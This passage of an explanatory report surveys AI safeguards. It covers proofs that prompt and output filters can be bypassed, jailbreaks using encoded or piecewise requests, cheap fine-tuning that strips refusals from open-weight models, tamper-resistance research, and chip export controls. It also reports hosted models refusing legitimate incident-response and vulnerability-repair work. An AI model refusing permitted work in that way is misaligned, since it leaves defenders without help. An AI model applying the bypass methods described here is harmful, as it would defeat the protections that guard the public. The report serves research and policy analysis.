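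When the rule is undecidable, a filter that stops everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs, though these could all be texts that nobody would ever want. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of ordinary use, some filter stops everything forbidden and still blocks harmless outputs as rarely as the developer likes, say once in a million. It works like a very large allowlist of common harmless texts, but the theorem provides no general way to compile that list.

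The proof also no longer applies once outputs have a maximum length, as every real chatbot's do. The number of possible texts is then finite, and a table could in principle hold the right verdict for each. Nobody could build such a table, so a length cap doesn't give developers a usable filter, but it does mean that undecidability alone cannot prove that a particular chatbot's filter has a hole. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the cases that a filter cannot check, so their proof shows only that such cases exist.

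### Coded answers and answers in pieces

Glukhov and colleagues make two further arguments that do apply to short outputs. One is that if a model can encode its answer in any way the user describes, and only the user knows how to decode it, then any harmless-looking text might be a forbidden answer in disguise. A filter that sees only the answer must then permit everything or nothing. Real models cannot follow every encoding reliably, although they have become better at it. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that this strict result does not cover a filter that reads the request along with the answer.

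The other argument is that a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted pieces. Someone might request the parts of a malicious program, each with an innocent use, in separate conversations and then join them. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot examine the finished program.

Even a filter that allowed only two different answers would leak, because the user could treat them as 0 and 1 and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 3,000-character answer would take 24,000 requests, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Extracting larger pieces takes fewer requests, but the user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also point out that a user can spread requests over several accounts or models so that no provider sees the whole pattern.

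This argument comes closer to supporting the defeat claim than undecidability does, at least for experts who need help with parts of a job they already understand. It is much weaker for novices, who would have to know most of the answer in advance.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

A company wants its filter to be much cheaper to run than the model, because otherwise filtering would nearly double the cost of each request. The best-known proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), shows that the resulting difference in computing power can leave a hole that no improvement to the filter will close.

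They used a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computing. The original version, from 1996, requires the solver to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Here n is the product of two large secret primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut of a few thousand steps. As far as anyone knows, everyone else must do all t squarings one after another, and adding more computers doesn't help. If t is a billion, the puzzle is cheap to make and expensive to open.

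In the proof, the attacker locks a forbidden request inside such a puzzle, which looks like random data to anyone who has not solved it. Harmless prompts also contain randomness, since people can word the same request in many ways, and the attacker hides the puzzle in that variation. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the hidden request, but the filter must decide sooner. If the filter could tell these prompts from harmless ones, it would be extracting information about the puzzle's contents too quickly, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is hard.

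Ball and colleagues proved that for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is some model that cannot be protected by any prompt filter much faster than the model itself. They designed that model to look for hidden puzzles and obey the instructions inside them, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They did not prove that ChatGPT or Claude behaves this way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* brought the result to a wider audience in December 2025, but its conclusion that the result should hold for "any filter-based alignment system" is broader than the theorem.

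Still, real models can often decode things that their filters cannot. Quanta reports that in October 2025 Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the proof, used a much simpler encoding to get forbidden requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The proof shows only that a bypass exists, while these researchers found one, though the companies could patch their filters against it. Ball and colleagues also give a good reason to take contrived examples seriously. Programmers considered a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

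### Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

Refusal training has a different weakness. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part's share, α, extremely small. But a model adjusts to the text in front of it, and each sentence typical of the bad part makes that part more likely to produce the next one. If α is above zero, a long enough prompt can make the bad part dominate. The number of sentences that guarantees this is

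n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

where β measures how strongly one sentence distinguishes the bad part from the good, and ε sets how close to fully bad behaviour the model must come.

This result is discouraging for developers because the number of sentences grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, so the bad part's initial share was between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Making α another million times smaller would add fewer than three. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may work against itself by raising β, which was about five times higher in a model with such training than in one without it.

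The theorem proves that such a prompt exists and limits how long it has to be, but a short prompt can be very hard to find. The proof builds its prompts from the bad part, which nobody can extract from a real model, so the experiments used a specially trained stand-in. They tested traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous technical knowledge. A model also may not divide neatly into two distinct parts.

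Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. But a cap of a few sentences would make a modern chatbot nearly useless, because people routinely give these models whole documents.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that most training makes harmful outputs rarer but doesn't eliminate them. To test whether this leftover behaviour persists in systems that also have filters, they put simple filters around a range of models and gave the filters more and more attempts to find a safe answer. The rate of harmful outputs fell, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that filters can never bring the rate to zero, because they identified harm mainly by keywords. Some of the remaining "harmful" answers may have been harmless, and a better filter might have caught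 others.

### Rewriting suspicious prompts

Instead of refusing a suspicious prompt, a defence can rewrite it into a safe one. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no such rewriter can have all three of these properties:

- It gives similar prompts similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if that score is below a limit. The rewriter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, including each one in a series whose scores get closer and closer to the limit. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt that the series approaches, whose score is exactly at the limit and so not safe. The argument works only if prompts can change smoothly into one another, which is only roughly true of text. Bhatt and colleagues checked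 the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

This basic theorem proves only that a barely unsafe prompt can get through. Proving that clearly dangerous prompts also get through requires assuming that the danger score rises steeply near the limit. The theorem does not apply to a filter that refuses prompts, because refusal treats two nearly identical prompts very differently if they fall on opposite sides of the limit. It therefore does not cover the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

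### Stronger filters and filters that look inside

If the filter has as much computing power as the model, Ball and colleagues' main theorem no longer applies. But the company pays roughly double for each request and must make sure the filter itself is trustworthy. Two-stage checks avoid most of that cost, but their quick first stage is still much weaker than the model.

Giving a filter more computing power doesn't always help. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a prompt filter much more powerful than the model can fail. They also prove that a powerful filter on the model's answers can fail when the harm is too hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Plain instructions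 for a known weapon are probably easier to recognise as harmful than a subtly unfair business plan.

Ball and colleagues' conclusion covers only filters outside the model, but a filter can also read the model's internal activity, as some of OpenAI's classifiers do. Such a filter could look for signs of the hidden request after the model has unlocked it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, proved that these filters can fail too if something as unpredictable as a strong cipher triggers the bad behaviour. But the proof assumes that someone could calculate the model's internal activity without the cipher's secret key. A model that responds to the trigger presumably has to use that key somewhere, so a filter that reads the right part of the model might still catch the bad behaviour.

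### What an older impossibility theorem left possible

Cryptographers have had longer to learn what a theorem of this kind means in practice. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, examines whether secrets in software can be hidden from the people running it, a problem film studios also faced with DVD players. An ideal obfuscator would scramble a program so that people with its code could learn nothing more than they could by using it. The paper proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

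The idea behind the proof uses two programs. One returns a secret answer when it receives a secret password, and nothing otherwise. The other takes a program as its input and reveals a further secret if that program turns the password into the answer. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs will almost certainly never guess the password, but anyone who has the first program's code, however well scrambled, can give it to the second program and get the further secret.

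Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and stressed, correctly, that weaker kinds of obfuscation might still work. According to *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024), researchers have achieved the ideal for some special classes of program, including point functions, which respond to only one input, like a password check. Barak and colleagues also proposed the weaker goal of scrambling any two programs that do the same thing so that nobody can tell which was which. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) showed how to achieve this, and cryptographers can use it to build public-key encryption and digital signatures, among other things.

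*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extended the impossibility beyond contrived programs. It showed that if the weaker kind of obfuscation exists, the ideal kind is impossible for many standard cryptographic functions when the attacker has certain extra information. A contrived counterexample can therefore be an early sign of a wider problem, even though the useful exceptions remain. The impossibility theorem is also mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model from the inside, because it shows that a program's code can reveal secrets that no practical number of queries would.

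### Narrower guarantees

AI developers can get firm guarantees too, if they promise less. The simplest way is to refuse everything doubtful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that returns only answers from an approved list. This guarantees that no unexpected text gets out, but it turns the model into something like a large lookup table. The developer would still have to check combinations of answers, since a user might assemble a forbidden answer from approved ones.

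Another option is to control what an AI agent does instead of what it writes. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, even though no filter can always predict from a program's text whether it will take them. The monitor must check every action before it happens and be able to stop it, and someone has to list the banned actions in advance. This suits an agent working on a company's computers much better than a chatbot whose answer could help someone build a weapon, because the chatbot's user would take the harmful step later, where the monitor has no access.

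For everything else, developers have to rely on measured risk. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ a × s × L

Here a is the chance that the user is an attacker, s is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer, and L is the least damage such an answer does. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 1% of the time, and each success does at least $1 billion of damage. The average loss is then at least $10 per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes with ordinary users. A provider that can't close the hole can still reduce this loss, for instance by checking identities to lower a or banning accounts to lower s.

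## Safeguards in models whose weights can be downloaded

Users download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, as a file that they can alter and pass on. The developer cannot patch the downloaded copies, inspect requests to them or ban the people using them. It can publish a safer version later, but the old file will still work.

In Schwartau's terms, the developer may never detect an attack and cannot respond to one, so the barrier has to hold by itself for as long as the model is worth misusing. Attackers can also fail as often as they like, so in the earlier example of 500 attempts, their chance of success rises from about 9% back to 99%.

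Classifiers don't help much either, because a user can choose not to run them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that classifiers are still useful to a business that wants its own chatbot to behave, but can't stop anyone from changing the model.

A film studio has much the same problem, since every player has to contain the key that unlocks its discs. But the studio has to put the film on the disc, whereas a model can be very useful without information on how to make a virus more dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore try to leave out a dangerous ability instead of locking it up, and leaving it out has worked better so far.

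### How cheaply refusals come off

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. OpenAI hosted that model, so it could at least inspect what customers sent to its fine-tuning service. The same year, Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 to remove most refusals from the largest of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 chat models. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents, could accidentally weaken refusals.

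*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Disabling that part made models much more willing to answer.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training barely changes the model's underlying abilities. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model keeps, so a little more training can bring them back. This fits Wolf and colleagues' account, in which training makes bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it.

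Most users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because they can download a model from which someone else has already removed them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many of these may be weak models or near-duplicates, so the count does not show how many people have a dangerous tool.

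### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the attacks make little progress. They reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another defence and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. The original tests had measured resistance only to particular attacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues chose not to use TAR even for comparison. They called it expensive and delicate, and noted that two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. By their account, attackers could consistently undo the existing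 defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some on the full collection of text and others on filtered versions.

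The researchers used a public test called WMDP-Bio instead of working with real weapons information. Its multiple-choice questions cover fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text used in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the text there.

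The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that did not list the possible answers. Yet the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They acknowledge that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests do not detect.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning throughout 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden subjects, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden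 biology.

The 10,000-step attack would cost only roughly $100 to run. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The attack used 24,453 documents that other researchers had already collected, and the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker might therefore need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a similar collection, and dangerous material would probably be harder to find than the documents that stood in for it. Nobody has established how much dangerous material an attacker would need. Still, the need for such material is a better barrier than refusal training, because the attacker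 has to supply the knowledge as well as the computing.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summary, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination did better against several kinds of attack, but it failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

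How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert with the summary could answer them easily. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found the right paper would gain little from a model that only repeats it. A stronger model might do more, for instance by combining twenty papers or explaining why an experiment failed.

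A model that never learned a subject might also be worse at searching for answers about it, since human experts search for answers in their field better than beginners do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether large models show the same difference. Until someone does, we can't tell how much protection filtering gives once a model can search the web.

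The same weakness reduces the harm to legitimate users, because a vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered model can give it the relevant papers. A company that hosts a filtered model could also connect it to a restricted library only for users it has vetted. This arrangement would be much harder for an attacker to exploit.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Hacking probably falls in between, because it involves some specialised knowledge but much of it is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can hardly leave out of a model it wants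 to sell to programmers.

### Attempts to improve on this in 2026

An earlier, smaller study by Lee and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues cite, reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters. No one seems to have published a replication on a model close in size to the leading open ones, which have a trillion parameters or more, about 150 times as many as O'Brien's. Several large developers said in 2025 that they filtered their training data, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

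Researchers have also tried to compare defences fairly. *TamperBench* (2026) says there is a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because each group chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine tampering attacks. A common test makes it harder for developers to pick attacks that suit their own defence, though they may start to design defences against those nine attacks.

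Results for defences added after training have been mostly poor. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reviews "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model. It concludes that they have tended to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods.

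*Preemptive LLM Unlearning* pursues the more ambitious goal of releasing a model that behaves normally but can't acquire a chosen ability later, even from new training data. This would address filtering's main remaining weakness against fine-tuning, since a filtered model can in principle still learn what was removed from its training data. According to the November framework, however, newer ideas such as mathematically verifiable security limits have not yet been demonstrated on the largest models. The record since TAR is a good reason to wait for independent attacks before relying on any of these methods.

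### Testing the worst case before release

If attackers can remove a model's safeguards, a developer can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI gave the model tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on security competitions in which it had to break into test systems.

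Even then, the model performed worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability in both areas. High is the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could seriously increase the risk of severe harm. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the larger gpt-oss model's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models, and OpenAI released it.

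This is a much more relevant test than counting refusals, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. OpenAI also let the model browse, which covers attackers who look up what the model doesn't know. But the result depends on how well OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, and OpenAI wanted to release it. Better training methods and tools may also make the same weights more capable years after release, and OpenAI can't withdraw them.

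Comparing each new model with existing open ones also allows the standard to drift. If every release may exceed the best existing open model by 5%, ten releases in a row can raise the level by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single developer makes a large difference. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, avoids this problem. OpenAI used both a fixed limit and a comparison with existing open models.

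### What a removable safeguard is worth

Time to first break says little about an open-weight model, since it is often close to zero. A better measure compares the cost of removing the safeguard, R, with the cost of getting the same ability in the cheapest other way, A. Both should include time, skill and the risk of being caught. An attacker will take the cheaper route, so the most that the safeguard can add to the attacker's costs is

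added cost = the smaller of R and A

Suppose an attacker could hire an expert for $50,000 or remove a model's refusals for $200. The safeguard adds only $200 to the attacker's costs. If a better defence raises the cost of removal to $60,000, the attacker hires the expert instead, and the safeguard adds $50,000. Making removal even harder would add nothing more. If another developer releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the cost of the attacker's alternative, A, drops to almost zero. The first developer's safeguard then adds almost nothing, even if nobody has broken it.

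The evidence so far gives rough values for R:

| Safeguard | Approximate cost of removal |
|---|---|
| Refusal training, for the first person to remove it | Under $200 for a large model in 2023 |
| Refusal training, once someone shares an altered copy | The time to find and download it |
| Filtered training data, with suitable text already collected | More than about $100 of computing for a small model |
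| Filtered training data, with no suitable text available | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert help |
| Filtered training data, if the needed facts fit in a prompt | The cost of finding those facts |

Users must also pay to run the model, although the safeguard doesn't add to that cost. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Criminals can rent suitable machines, but the memory requirement still limits how many people benefit from a downloaded model with no refusals.

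### How the developers of late 2026 handled it

Mistral, a French company, released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in two stages. On 6 October it offered the model only through its own servers. For the next three weeks, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. Testing such a version makes sense for an open model, because attackers will eventually have an unrestricted one too. The delay also gave Mistral a last chance to decide against releasing the weights.

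When it released the weights at the end of the month, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests in its tests. It measured lower rates for three Chinese models: about 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures describe how the unmodified models respond to a fixed set of requests. They are useful to a company choosing a model for its staff, but they don't measure how hard it is to remove the refusals.

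Z.ai's GLM-5.3 illustrates the difference. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker adds that in another set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise these results, but the high bypass rates fit the earlier findings about open models.

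The potential harm was greater than with the Llama models of 2023. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and considered it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In Anthropic's tests with known browser flaws, it wrote a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because of this ability. About five months later, anyone could download a model that was close to it in this ability.

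Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) promoted the release as a way for customers to run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, its general policy for severe risks, calls for specialised tests and safeguards for its most advanced models. Such a policy can affect whether a company releases a model, but not what people do with it afterwards.

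Ergo's licence is a further, legal safeguard. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes it as fairly generous but not open-source. Licence terms can influence a company that employs lawyers and has assets to lose, but they are unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal, because Amazon would have to identify the person before it could enforce them.

### The argument over releasing weights

Defenders of open release point out that hosted models fail legitimate users as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral makes the same argument with a test that requires a model to reproduce and then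 repair a real software flaw. An early version of Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task.

Programmes for vetted defenders, such as OpenAI's, could solve part of this problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Businesses also worry about losing access altogether, as Fable 5's users did in June. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "it's impossible to cut off access" to a model whose weights are public. This benefits hospitals and banks, but it worries critics because criminals can't be cut off either.

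George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, complained in November that nearly the best capabilities were now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objected to offering altered models to everyone on a public site. Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks, and in October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but similar models stayed up. The developer of one tool for removing refusals replied that an altered model is simply an "answering machine", which people can use for good or bad purposes.

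Woodward's point is practical because a popular site gives the defender a place to intervene, as Napster's central index did. Taking down altered copies would not stop an expert, but it would make them harder to get for everyone who depends on the expert's work. It would also take useful tools away from security researchers who have the same trouble with refusals as Hugging Face's own team.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats open release as valuable for research and innovation, but calls for developers to build protection into the models themselves and test it against realistic threats. It describes the available methods as being at an early stage. For biology, a developer could already combine filtered training data with a worst-case test and a staged release. For hacking, where filtering would probably remove too much useful skill, the main decision is still whether to publish the weights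 at all.

Neither side has good evidence about actual harm. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of publicly attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attacks with a downloaded model are harder to trace than the 2025 espionage campaign, which used a model running on Anthropic's servers.

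## Export controls on AI chips and limits built into hardware

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model, but anyone who wants to train a rival model or serve a large one to many users still needs thousands of specialised chips. Compute controls are legal or technical limits on who can obtain or use those chips. A government can block exports by requiring licences. It can also require chips to report their location or what they are running, or to block certain uses. Export controls on AI chips have been in place for four years, while limits built into the chips are mostly still proposals.

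### The US rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), which runs US export controls, tightened the rule a year later.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, found the first legal way around it by making versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has about 15% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but very fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

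Policy then changed direction several times. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in January. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20.

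The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, it removed most of the Diffusion Rule and added controls on rented computing. The main rules in force in December 2026 are:

- Chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, need a licence for China, which BIS will normally refuse.
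- BIS considers the H200 and weaker chips case by case. Shipments of a model to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and a US laboratory must test the chips first.
- Companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever their offices or data centres are.
- Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to such companies.
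- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence because of the risk of smuggling, with an exception for American companies.

The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies to data centres with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work across a network count as one.

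### How many chips smugglers move

Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. Estimates of the volume smuggled since then vary widely.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated chip smuggling by extrapolating from reported cases in 2024. Later estimates count chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. *No Red Flags* (2026), by the semiconductor analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman, measures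 the smuggled chips by the electricity they use.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | By late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

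If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although it covers a longer period.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been sent towards China, a total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to 530,000 on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell and added an allowance for chips that never reached a dealer, which gave 700,000.

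These figures agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but each depends on guesses about what went undetected. Without the other adjustments, assuming a detection rate of 80% would raise 282,000 to about 350,000, while assuming 10% would raise it to 2.8 million.

Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues report that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits servers with several advanced AI chips much better than ordinary servers.

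They also note that China reports importing 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. This is much weaker evidence, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sent them. A server shipped legally through a third country would produce the same mismatch.

### The main cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged volume in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the indictment, they state that $510 million of these reached China and suggest that most of the rest did too.

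The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. At Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia found machines equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap does not prove it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation.

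Most other cases are much smaller. In one, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, according to a plea agreement. Singapore has charged three men over servers worth $390 million. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted chips were also entering China through universities.

Allen describes how smugglers deceived inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines and showing them those machines instead. Buyers pay for this work through higher prices. One order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, while Epoch AI lists another batch at about $25,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price.

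The US Bureau of Industry and Security has had little money to enforce export controls compared with what smugglers earn. CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget of about $55 million.

### How much the leak matters

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, or 3% of the world total. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic factories, out of about 22 million worldwide. Smuggling would then have increased China's stock by more than half, but raised its share of the world's computing power only from about 5.5% to 8.5%.

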